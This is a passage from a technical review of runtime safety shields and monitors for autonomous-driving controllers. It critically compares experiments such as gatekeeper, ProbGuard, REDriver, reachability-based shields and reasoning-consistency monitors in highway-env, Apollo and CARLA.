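Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the shield has time to compute while the snake moves along a corridor. In a first experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead, and the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. The computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. It stayed below one second for up to 17 steps, reached about three seconds in the worst case at 20, and took minutes near 30. They recommend the method for tasks in which the system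 can wait for the result, which a car on a highway can't do.

### Waiting for a better moment to fall back

Ordinary model predictive shielding tests whether the car can switch to the fallback after one update interval. If the fallback is blocked at that moment, the shield intervenes, even if the controller's plan is safe and the fallback would work a few seconds later. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare this method with gatekeeper, which tests many switching times and lets the controller continue if any of them works. They prove that gatekeeper lets the controller act whenever the ordinary shield does, and possibly in more situations.

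The extra switching times help when the fallback is only temporarily unavailable. In a simulated highway test, the car's own lane was clear and the fallback was a change to an empty lane further to the side, but another vehicle was moving in the lane between them. The ordinary shield started the lane change unnecessarily, while gatekeeper drove straight on. Over five trials, gatekeeper left the controller in charge all of the time, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary shield. Its average computing time was 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary shield. The extra switching times don't help a car that brakes for a stopped obstacle, because if it can't stop by braking one second from now, it can't stop by braking later.

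The result comes from only five trials, all with the same arrangement of vehicles. Gatekeeper also searched up to six seconds ahead for a time to switch to the fallback and then simulated three seconds of it, so it relied on predicting the other vehicle's motion for up to nine seconds. The car may have no working fallback until the switching time, and an unexpected move by the other vehicle before then could leave it without an escape.

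### Finding a better route around an obstacle

In the shield of Jin and colleagues, a fallback controller guarantees that every move is safe regardless of the horizon, and prediction only helps to choose among safe moves. If the controller's plan would become unsafe within the next N steps, the shield simulates nearby moves, including its own corrections, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

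The team tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the agent's learned route. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented a collision but left the agent stuck in front of the obstacles. With N set to zero, the predictive shield also left it stuck, in a loop. With N set to one, the agent found a way around and took on average 6.2% more steps than the shortest path. Setting N to two reduced this to 4.6% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

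In the second test, a closed gate opened at the third time step. The simple shield waited in front of it and reached the goal in the fewest possible steps, while the predictive versions took 5 to 7% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that the simple shield's result was luck. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent would have done better to go around.

Moving obstacles are harder to predict. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of these grids. On a highway, if another car can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², its possible positions cover a 5-metre stretch of road after one second and an 80-metre stretch after four. A monitor that rules out every possible collision therefore has to reject more actions the further ahead it looks, unless it also accounts for the ego car's ability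 to react.

### Faulty route commands in highway-env

In June 2026, two researchers published an experiment in highway-env in which a car's mission was to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas, and stay on a route that could still be completed. They inserted faults into the high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint. The experiment required prediction because the problem often wasn't visible in the current traffic. A car that follows a faulty command can keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still fail its mission, so mission success doesn't measure how often the car avoids a collision.

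The experiment included 108 drives with each of four set-ups. The success rate was 44% with three of them: no monitor, a monitor that checked only the current state, and a Simplex monitor. With the predictive monitor, it was 73%. The Simplex monitor was adapted from Simplex-Drive, a safety framework for learned driving controllers that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*.

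With this many runs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the predictive monitor differs from the Simplex monitor in two ways, because it looks ahead and also has rules about the mission. The Simplex monitor checks only driving safety, so it would miss a skipped checkpoint at any horizon. A second experiment, which changed only the horizon of the predictive monitor, gives a better idea of what looking ahead adds:

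| Horizon (steps) | Mission success | Future faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 97% | 15% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 94% | 15% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 86% | 15% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 73% | 78% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 73% | 75% | 15% | 5.5 |

The success rate rose sharply as the monitor's horizon increased from two steps to four, then levelled off. If the two experiments are comparable, most of the improvement over the 44% success rate without a monitor came from extending the horizon from one step to four. Restricted-zone violations were equally common at every horizon.

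The researchers explain that monitors with short horizons react too late. This seems to conflict with their figures, since the one-step monitor detected the most faults and triggered the fallback about three times as often as the four-step monitor. Both could be true if late detections were still counted. A one-step monitor might notice a skipped checkpoint only when the car can no longer reach it, then trigger the fallback repeatedly without being able to save the mission. A monitor that rejects the faulty command earlier would have less to detect later.

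The other possibility is that the one-step monitor is too sensitive. The false-rejection test makes this less likely, because the monitor rejected only 1% of feasible commands in drives without faults. Detection times would settle the question, but the horizon results don't include them.

In those fault-free drives, the share of feasible commands that the monitor rejected rose from 1% when it looked one step ahead to 2% at two steps, 8% at four and 11% at six. It then fell to 2% at eight, which is probably noise. All the test's success rates and average fallback counts are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that the test included very few drives at each horizon. The researchers consider four steps the best compromise, and the success rates support that choice better than the false-rejection rates do.

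In all 30 failed missions examined, the monitor triggered the fallback, but the fallback did not prevent the failure. Twenty-four involved a failure of driving safety, the category that would include a collision, and six involved a restricted zone. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. Detection was late or missing in only nine, so a more capable fallback would probably help more than looking further ahead.

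In a smaller test with 36 drives per method, a trained neural network issued the commands. On its own, the network succeeded in 28% of its missions, compared with 25% with a shield that checked only driving safety and 75% with the predictive monitor.

### Warnings from a learned model

A monitor can also learn from recorded drives what tends to happen next. ProbGuard, also the source of the countdown for traffic-law deadlines, uses such recordings to estimate the probability that the car will stay safe, and issues a warning when it falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it with Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

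ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a drive to a few true-or-false statements, such as "the light is red" or "the car is moving." Each combination of true and false values is one state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in the recordings and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

A chain with two driving states shows how this gives a forecast. Suppose a car with a clear road ahead gets too close to another vehicle 30% of the time and otherwise finishes its drive safely. A car that is too close gets back to a clear road 80% of the time and crashes 20% of the time. Over all possible sequences, the probability of finishing the drive safely is about 92% from a clear road and 74% when the car is too close. With a threshold of 80%, the monitor would warn only when the car is too close,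 while a threshold of 95% would make it warn even on a clear road.

For each of seven scenarios, Wang and colleagues built a chain from 30 recorded drives. They measured the time between the first warning and the violation, and compared it with the warning time of REDriver, which warns when a robustness value falls below a chosen margin. In the table, each tool's thresholds become stricter from left to right, and times are averages in seconds.

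| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard 0.3 | ProbGuard 0.5 | ProbGuard 0.7 | REDriver 0.4 | REDriver 0.8 | REDriver 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
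| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, is less impressive given ProbGuard's false alarms. When the team ran it on safe drives from six scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, the strictest setting. A monitor that warns on every drive will also warn early before a real violation, so the warning times at 0.7 are weak evidence of how well ProbGuard predicts violations.

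That leaves only the 0.3 column as useful. Compared with REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in scenarios 2 and 6, at the same time in scenarios 1 and 7, and later in scenarios 3, 4 and 5. Compared with REDriver at its loosest setting, it warned earlier in every scenario except the third. But the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for REDriver, and its strictest setting may also produce many false alarms. A fair comparison would set both tools to the same false-alarm rate and compare their warning times.

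Some warnings came too late to be of much use. A car braking at 5 m/s² slows by only 1.7 metres per second in 0.34 seconds. A single ProbGuard check takes about a tenth of a second, ten times as long as the average warning time in scenario 4. Wang and colleagues suggest running the check only every half second to a second to limit the computing load, but a violation could then happen before the next check.

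Scenario 3, a left turn, shows why the threshold is hard to choose. When the car is moving slowly and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, the chain gives a 47% risk of collision. With a priority vehicle ahead, the risk is 57%. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warns only when the risk exceeds 70%, so it warns in neither situation. At 0.5, it warns in the second, and at 0.7 in both. These risks are far higher than in normal driving because the scenarios were designed to produce violations, so a chain built from such drives could greatly overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic.

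The driving experiment measured only how early the warnings came, not whether acting on them would have prevented the violations. The researchers did test interventions on simulated household robots, where ProbGuard passed the predicted risk to the robot's language model and let it choose again. This reduced unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, but completed tasks also fell from 59% to 48%. These results can't be transferred to a car, which may have less than a second to react.

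The estimates are also uncertain. The researchers used 30 drives, but they calculated that they would need between 185 and 1,016 to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even with enough drives, that guarantee would not cover errors in the choice of states. For example, if the states leave out how long the car ahead has been braking, the chain treats the start and the end of an emergency stop alike.

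### When the model doesn't match the vehicle

A longer horizon can also make up for an inaccurate model of the vehicle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They had calculated in advance the positions and headings from which the fallback controller could bring the robot back without leaving this corridor. The monitor predicts where the robot would be if it kept following the proposed command for a number of 0.05-second steps. If the fallback controller couldn't recover from that position and heading, it takes over from the current one immediately.

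To test the monitor, the team reversed the main controller's steering commands. In a simulation that used exactly the same equations of motion as the monitor, looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path in all 4,000 runs.

The next simulator added wheel slip and sensor noise. With one step of lookahead, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres, and with five steps it still left the corridor in every configuration. With ten steps, it strayed by at most 0.81 metres on the same circular path. In tests on the physical robot, ten steps kept it in the corridor with either of two fallback controllers, but when the monitor could switch between the two, the robot left the corridor in 3 of 43 interventions. With 15 steps and a single fallback controller, it strayed by at most 0.68 metres.

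In these tests, the longer horizon worked as a safety margin. The monitor handed over control earlier, which left room for slipping wheels and late measurements. Similarly, for the car at 30 metres per second, a monitor that allows for two seconds of idling before braking would raise the required gap to a stopped obstacle from 120 to 150 metres. At this speed, a designer could get the same margin without a longer horizon by assuming that the car brakes at 3.75 m/s² instead of 5, which makes it clearer which error the margin is meant to cover. Either method makes the monitor intervene more often.

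### When an invariant is enough

A monitor with a sound invariant doesn't need a longer horizon to keep the car safe. For example, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield in highway-env that enforces a distance of 20 metres over an infinite horizon. Computing the shield before the drive took from 0.1 seconds for two lanes at a fixed speed to 50 seconds for three lanes at variable speed. During the drive, the shield uses the precomputed result, so it doesn't need to search through future traffic.

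Looking ahead can still improve the driving. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future interventions to a condition that already ensures safety. Its filter may correct a command that is safe for now if a larger correction now is likely to reduce the total correction over time. For a car, that could mean easing off early instead of braking hard later. The shields of Kim and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues similarly use prediction to avoid a needless lane change or find a way around an obstacle.

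Prediction matters for safety itself when no sound invariant is available, which can happen when the monitor doesn't know enough about its surroundings. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) explains that a system which knows only the safe area it currently perceives generally can't guarantee safety forever without strong assumptions about what comes next. It can only check a limited period and repeat the check as new data arrive. A monitor that checks only the next second may also find out too late that a later stage of its route is blocked.

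In such cases, the horizon should be at least long enough for the fallback to work. For a car braking from 30 metres per second at 5 m/s², that means six seconds plus the time until braking starts. A longer horizon is worthwhile only if the predictions remain accurate enough. Neither the route experiment nor ProbGuard's driving tests measured how many violations the monitor prevents at a given rate of false rejections, which is the relevant test.

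## Tests with complete driving software and written traffic laws

A controller in highway-env chooses among five actions, so a shield can test each one. Complete driving software instead produces a planned path, a list of points giving the car's intended position and speed over the next few seconds. Baidu's Apollo, for example, typically plans hundreds of points at once and keeps replacing the plan as the car drives.

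A monitor for such a system has to check the whole path against many rules at once, including those on traffic lights, lane changes and speed limits. If it rejects the path, it has no short list of alternatives to choose from, and emergency braking is too drastic for a plan that stops the car slightly too far over a line. Several monitors therefore repair the plan by changing only the part that breaks a rule.

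### How REDriver repairs a plan

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the Chinese traffic laws that LawBreaker had turned into temporal logic. Apollo consists of separate modules that exchange messages. The perception module interprets the sensor data, the planning module draws the path, and the control module turns the path into throttle, brake and steering commands. REDriver intercepts the plan as it passes from the planning module to the control module, and it doesn't need access to the inner workings of either.

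REDriver combines the planned path with Apollo's forecast of other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, then computes the robustness value of each rule over this predicted drive. If a value is below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest moment when it drops that low. It then calculates how strongly each quantity at that moment, such as speed or position, affects the robustness value, and changes the one with the greatest effect.

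In the researchers' example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line, and Apollo predicts that the light will be red in eight seconds. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the line after six seconds and just past it after eight. The red-light rule takes effect within 2 metres of the line, so the margin at six seconds is 6.15. This is the first point in the plan where the margin is below the threshold of 10. REDriver moves this point back by 7.7 metres, which raises the margin to 13.85. The correction overshoots the threshold because the formula includes the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction separately. REDriver attributes half of the effect to each, but moving the car changes both distances.

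The rest of the plan is unchanged, so the last point is still beyond the stop line. The repaired plan also asks the car to cover 3.3 metres in the two seconds before the moved point and 16.6 metres in the two seconds after it, which few cars could manage. Apollo will have produced a new plan long before the car gets that far, which makes these problems less serious. Sun and colleagues accept such inconsistencies because avoiding them would require a full physical model of the car, which they consider equivalent to rebuilding the planning module.

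They prove that each repair increases a smoothed version of the robustness value, but not that the value becomes positive, that the car can follow the repaired path, or that the next plan will be better.

REDriver runs a second check after the control module for rules about lights and indicators, which aren't part of the planned path. The commands for these are mostly on or off, so REDriver switches them to the required setting.

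### Which laws REDriver could enforce

The researchers used the LGSVL simulator to replay situations in which Apollo was known to break the law, and ran each experiment 100 times. They counted a law as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the runs. On its own, Apollo obeyed the law in fewer than half of the runs in every chosen situation.

| Article | Subject | Largest average gain in pass rate |
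|---|---|---|
| 38, three clauses | Green, yellow and red lights | 55.8 percentage points |
| 44 | Lane changes | 30 points |
| 46, one clause | Speed limits | 44 points |
| 51, two clauses | Traffic lights | 35 points |

Seven other entries on the list failed, covering overtaking, turn signals, warning lights, other signals, and one further clause each on speed limits and traffic lights. Sun and colleagues attribute all seven failures to missing software support. For example, REDriver correctly sent the command to switch on the fog lights, but the simulated car had no fog lights and ignored it. These failures provide little evidence about the method, but they leave half of the list untested.

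The gains in the table are somewhat flattering, because each is the best result from 13 thresholds tried on the same situations. A designer has to fix the threshold before the drive. The detailed results for Article 38 show how much the choice matters:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40% | 73% | 99% | 80% |
| Single-direction | 18% | 26% | 96% | 35% |
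| T-junction | 45% | 41% | 55% | 43% |

With a threshold of zero, REDriver acts only when it predicts a violation, which is sometimes too late. At 1.0 and above, it changes plans that need no repair, because many lawful plans have a robustness value of exactly 1. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans it changed from 4% to 43% at the single-direction junction and from 8% to 52% at the T-junction. These results also weaken the comparison between ProbGuard and REDriver, in which REDriver was set to thresholds of up to 1.2, because its longest warning times came from a setting its developers had found overcautious.

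The T-junction result counts as a success under the 50% criterion, although the car still broke the law in 45 of 100 runs. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between 45 and 55 passes. Traffic at the junction was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command, which is designed to override the planned path, including any repairs to it.

At the other two junctions, Apollo's main fault was excessive caution. It sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to pass. REDriver made it drive on, which a shield that can only brake could not have done. This cut the average journey at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to about 45. Much of REDriver's improvement is therefore in obeying the law and keeping traffic moving rather than preventing crashes.

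Checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12 milliseconds. Repairs moved the path by less than a metre on average.

### What came after REDriver

Later work in this line moved away from adjusting individual points. *FixDrive* (2025) searches a recorded drive for the moment when a robustness value fell too low, which can be a near miss. It then sends a description and a picture of the scene to a multimodal language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments. The model proposes a change of driving strategy, which FixDrive translates into a formal language and tests in the simulator. This repairs the driver's general behaviour between drives, so it can't intervene when a car is about to run a red light.

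In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) returned to checks during the drive, with rules that people can write without temporal logic. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For a car, the event could be that it detects a pedestrian or that rain starts, the condition could be that an obstacle is within a given distance, and the response could be to stop or carry out a predefined action. The language also covers household robots and programs that run code, where the response can be to ask the user for permission.

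In driving tests based on FixDrive's law-breaking scenarios, the AgentSpec rules prevented every violation and added milliseconds of overhead. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The gap suggests that much of the success depends on who or what writes the rules. Because the tests used known problem scenarios, they also don't show how the rules would perform in situations their writers hadn't anticipated, or how often they would interrupt lawful driving.

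Two systems from late 2026 repair paths during the drive without starting from traffic law. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a program that plans a recovery manoeuvre when the driving system's own proposals fail its check. The program checks the recovery path fully before the car follows it, then uses lighter checks that can interrupt the manoeuvre if a hazard appears. If no path passes, the car brakes, but the program does not apply the same check to the braking. Braking is therefore the least certain part of this design, whereas in the shield of Prebet and colleagues it is the one action that the proof always covers.

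*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a method that makes small corrections to a driving policy's path only when estimates of feasibility and recoverability call for them. In one test, which used a recorded scene, a vehicle entered the ego car's path from the side near a red light. The method intervened three times, mainly changing the points 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead and raising the planned speed at the one-second point. A shield that can only brake could not have raised the speed. However, this is a single scene, and a correction that depends on estimates carries no guarantee.

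### Checking every position another car could reach

A different approach keeps the guarantee by computing which parts of the road cars could occupy at each future moment. A car's reachable set contains every state it could be in at a given moment, and a monitor can use it to rule out any path that might lead to a collision with another car. Wang and Althoff built such a shield for a controller trained by reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*.

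The shield first works out where each surrounding vehicle could physically go. In the experiments, no car could brake or accelerate at more than 11.5 m/s², so its possible positions two seconds ahead cover a 46-metre stretch along the road, plus the length of the car. The shield then uses traffic rules to narrow this area. It assumes that other vehicles stay in permitted lanes, don't reverse and don't exceed the speed limit by more than a set factor, and that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the ego car. If it detects that a vehicle has broken one of these assumptions, it adjusts or drops the assumption for that vehicle.

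The shield then computes where the ego car could go without entering any of these areas. It searches this space for the path that changes the controller's commands least, measured by the sum of the squared changes. The path covers two seconds and must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. If the shield finds no such path, the car continues on the last path that met these conditions, which still ends in a safe state.

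A distance rule such as RSS assumes that the worst thing the car ahead can do is brake hard. That assumption is enough for two cars in one lane, but a car in the next lane might stay there, cut in sharply or drift across slowly, and none of these movements is the worst in every situation. Wang and Althoff compare the hard-braking prediction with a reachable set, which contains every position the other vehicle could reach. In their example, both methods are safe when they look 0.4 seconds ahead, but at one second the hard-braking prediction leaves out a vehicle that changes lanes, while the reachable set still contains it. The two methods also work together, because the state at the end of each path is safe only if the car then has a safe distance to the vehicles in front and behind.

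To test the shield, the researchers made 2,816 scenarios from recordings of German motorway traffic and had the ego car propose random actions:

| How the run ended | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No safe path from the starting state | 17.6% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.5% |
| Reached the goal | 23.8% |
| Ran out of time | 47.1% |

The ego car never caused a collision, even though its controller chose actions at random. Many runs timed out, as expected with such a controller. Among the runs that had a safe start, about one in seven ended in a crash that the researchers attribute to another vehicle. Their guarantee of *legal safety* holds only as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Some of the crashes probably result from the set-up, because a recorded vehicle can't brake when the ego car does something the original driver didn't.

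Computing time is the other weakness. The shield was meant to replan every 0.4 seconds, but one full check took 0.47 seconds on average. Wang and Althoff expect it to run faster once all of it is in C++. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes precise verification in complex traffic as too slow to run during a drive, and proposes using a neural network to speed up operations on approximate sets. With any such shortcut, the guarantee fails if the computed set leaves out even one position that another car could reach.

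The most recent version, *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), combines reachable sets with a large language model. The language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks pairs of actions, for example "stop" and "stay in lane". *SanDRA* turns each pair into a temporal-logic formula, adds the traffic rules, and computes the states the car could reach while satisfying all of them. If that set becomes empty at any moment within the planning period, the car cannot carry out the actions lawfully, and the system moves on to the next pair. This works like the ranked shield from highway-env, but with a far more detailed check. If every pair fails, or the language model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe path.

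Lin and colleagues report that the system provided provably safe actions even in dense simulated traffic, and lawful ones where possible. The exact set is generally impossible to compute, so the system uses a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the actions won't work, but they may also fail when it isn't empty. The guarantee therefore has to come from the concrete path that a planner finds inside the set, or from the fail-safe path. It also depends on the forecast of the other cars. Some of the tests used only their most likely movements, which is a much weaker basis than everything they could lawfully do.

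### Monitors for models that drive from images and text

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text directly into driving actions. They have no separate planning module with a readable forecast of the traffic, so a monitor has less information to check. Some monitors still apply an external safety rule. *Argus* (2025), for example, checks the planned path of such an end-to-end system against the predicted movements of nearby road users, and switches to a fallback controller if it finds a hazard. Other monitors check only whether the path is consistent with, for example, the route instruction or the model's own explanation.

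In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor of each kind on a model called LMDrive. They mainly studied the text that the model receives, and rewrote separate notices such as "turn left" and "pedestrians ahead" as connected instructions telling the model to turn left but yield to the pedestrians first. They ran the tests in CARLA, a detailed simulator of urban traffic, on 16 routes through eight towns, with five repetitions of each route. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. An infraction score of 1 means there were no infractions.

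| Set-up (after extra training of the model) | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.5 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With two-second TTC monitor | 22.0 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With direction monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| With rewritten text | 40.5 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With rewritten text and direction monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The time-to-collision (TTC) monitor applies an external rule that triggers emergency braking whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds. It cut the driving score by about a third and made infractions worse. Li and colleagues found that the car kept braking needlessly and starting again until the simulator ended the run because the car was blocked.

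The same two-second limit had worked well in highway-env. Speed is one likely reason for the difference. A car moving at 3 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 5 metres away has a TTC of 1.7 seconds, but it can stop in less than a metre by braking at 5 m/s². This situation is common in town traffic. The monitors also responded differently, as the highway shield tried the controller's next-best action first, while this monitor always braked hard.

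As the car approaches a junction where the route turns left or right, the direction monitor checks that the last point of the model's path lies at least 20 degrees to that side. It also checks that the car is moving within about 1.5 seconds of applying the throttle. The monitor follows the Simplex pattern, so if a check fails, CARLA's own rule-based driver takes control for at least one second.

Neither check triggered in 96 logged drives, so the experiment can't show whether the handover would help. It is also unclear from the logs whether the model made no such mistakes or the monitor missed them. Yet the score fell by 4.7 points when the researchers combined the monitor with the rewritten text. They attribute the drop to the software around the monitor, which limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of the maximum in every frame, even when no check had failed. The model made sharper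 evasive manoeuvres with the rewritten text, and the limits restricted them.

This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues reached it by elimination and didn't rerun the test with the limit removed. The drop is also less certain than they suggest. They treat a difference as meaningful when the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but these two overlap slightly. The loss from the TTC monitor clearly meets that criterion.

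### Comparing the stated manoeuvre with the path

Some newer models explain their decisions before they act. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, writes a short reason such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined whether a monitor could use the reason as a rule for checking the path.

The researchers collected 150 pairs in simulation, each containing a reason and a path, and judged them by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 pairs with a reliable reason, 26 had a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

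The simplest monitor translates the reason and the path into fixed labels and compares them. A better one gives both to a language model, the judge, which scores how well they match. However, a path is only a series of positions, which doesn't show how the car moved within its lane. In one example, the driving model's stated reason described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the direction the car had been facing. The road curved right, and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of its lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the reason described. The *lane-aware* monitor therefore also gives the judge the car's position within its lane.

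| Monitor and judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False positives (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, no judge | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Path only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

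Lane information helped every judge, and the best combination reached 0.82 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false positives. Speed is a problem because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Only Jev, which picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, was nearly fast enough, and it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap.

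A mismatch does not necessarily mean that a path is unsafe. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. If the car had braked at every alarm, about seven in ten of the interventions would have been unnecessary. A simple rule that flagged a path if any road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds did worse, flagging four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. This was a weaker baseline than safety monitors such as Argus, which need some information that the simulator doesn't provide.

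The other two unsafe paths matched the model's stated plan, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have passed them. It would also pass a path that faithfully followed a bad reason, such as Alpamayo's proposal to nudge left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. People removed such reasons beforehand in the experiment, but a car on the road would need an automatic way to do this, which doesn't yet exist for this monitor. The researchers also worked only with recorded pairs, so the alarms never influenced the driving.

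### What detailed simulators add and lose

Tests with complete driving software reveal problems that tests in a simple simulator can't. In highway-env, the car carries out whatever action the shield selects. In Apollo, a stop command from elsewhere in the software can cancel a repair, and in the LMDrive tests, the wrapper around an inactive monitor may have affected the results more than the monitor itself did. The detailed simulators also have junctions, pedestrians and traffic lights, which are needed to test most traffic laws.

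The results are harder to repeat, however. Running the same scenario twice in LGSVL can give different outcomes, mainly because many parts of the software run at the same time, so Sun and colleagues needed 100 runs of each scenario. Detailed simulation is also slow. The CARLA comparison had 80 drives per set-up, compared with 1,000 in the largest highway-env experiments, and most of its driving scores are uncertain by two to four points. Replaying recorded traffic, as the test of policy editing did, makes comparisons fairer because both versions of the driver meet identical traffic, but the other vehicles can't react to the car.

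Comparisons between monitors are even weaker. REDriver ran with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in LGSVL, while FixDrive ran with Apollo 9.0 in a different simulator, so a better result for FixDrive could come from the newer driving software.

Guarantees are the hardest property to keep with complete driving software. A proof about the car's motion requires a model of everything between the monitor's decision and the wheels, and nobody has such a model for Apollo or LMDrive. Wang and Althoff could give the strongest guarantee among these systems because they used one of the least complete driving set-ups. Their shield computes the final path itself from equations for the car's motion, and their simulator supplies the positions of the other vehicles directly.

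## Failures caused by wrong assumptions about the simulator, the sensors or the controller

Wrong assumptions can undermine a shield even in highway-env, which has far fewer parts than complete driving software. The organisers of the ABZ challenge published a written specification alongside their simulator. Prebet and colleagues proved their theorem for cars that behave as the specification describes, but the simulated cars behaved differently.

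### A "slower" action that speeds the car up

In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. But the agents that the organisers supplied only change the car's target speed, in steps of 5 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its target is 20, "slower" lowers the target to 15. The car is still below its target, so it accelerates.

Suppose this car is 11 metres from a stopped vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 10 metres. If it instead accelerates at 5 m/s² towards its new target, it hits the vehicle after about 0.9 seconds, at more than 14 m/s. Even with more room, a second "slower" action would only bring the car back to 10 m/s.

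The safety proof depends on braking to keep the car inside the invariant, so it doesn't apply to such a car.

Prebet and colleagues set the simulator to let the network brake, idle or accelerate directly, and trained a new network. Their results therefore don't cover the supplied agents. Bombarda and colleagues kept those agents, and their enforcer can increase a gap that is too short only by choosing "slower". Their low crash count suggests that the car's speed was seldom far below its target when the enforcer intervened, but they didn't measure this.

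The new setting is also easy to get wrong. It takes two numbers, the minimum and maximum acceleration. If someone enters the three intended values, −5, 0 and 5, the simulator spreads the actions between the first two. The three actions would then be −5, −2.5 and 0, and the car could never speed up.

### Front cars that seldom brake hard

Reinforcement learning penalises a controller for following too closely only when this leads to a crash. If the car ahead hardly ever brakes hard, a controller that follows at a dangerous distance is rewarded for speed and almost never penalised. The standard ABZ training lasts 20,000 steps, so if emergency stops happened once in 10,000 steps, the controller would encounter about two.

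Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator drew its starting states from a small part of the permitted range. When they trained their second network in harsher traffic, they started 80% of the drives in states from which braking could still prevent a crash. The table compares the results of drives started from each network's unsafe states.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
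| Traffic in training | Default | Frequent emergency stops |
| Regions of unsafe states | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The counts show that neither network is safe without a shield, but they are not crash rates, because the starting states were chosen for the mistakes the network makes there. The two searches also differed, since the first covered traffic with two cars and the second up to five. The second network's higher counts therefore don't mean that it drives worse.

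### Crashes that depend on the time step

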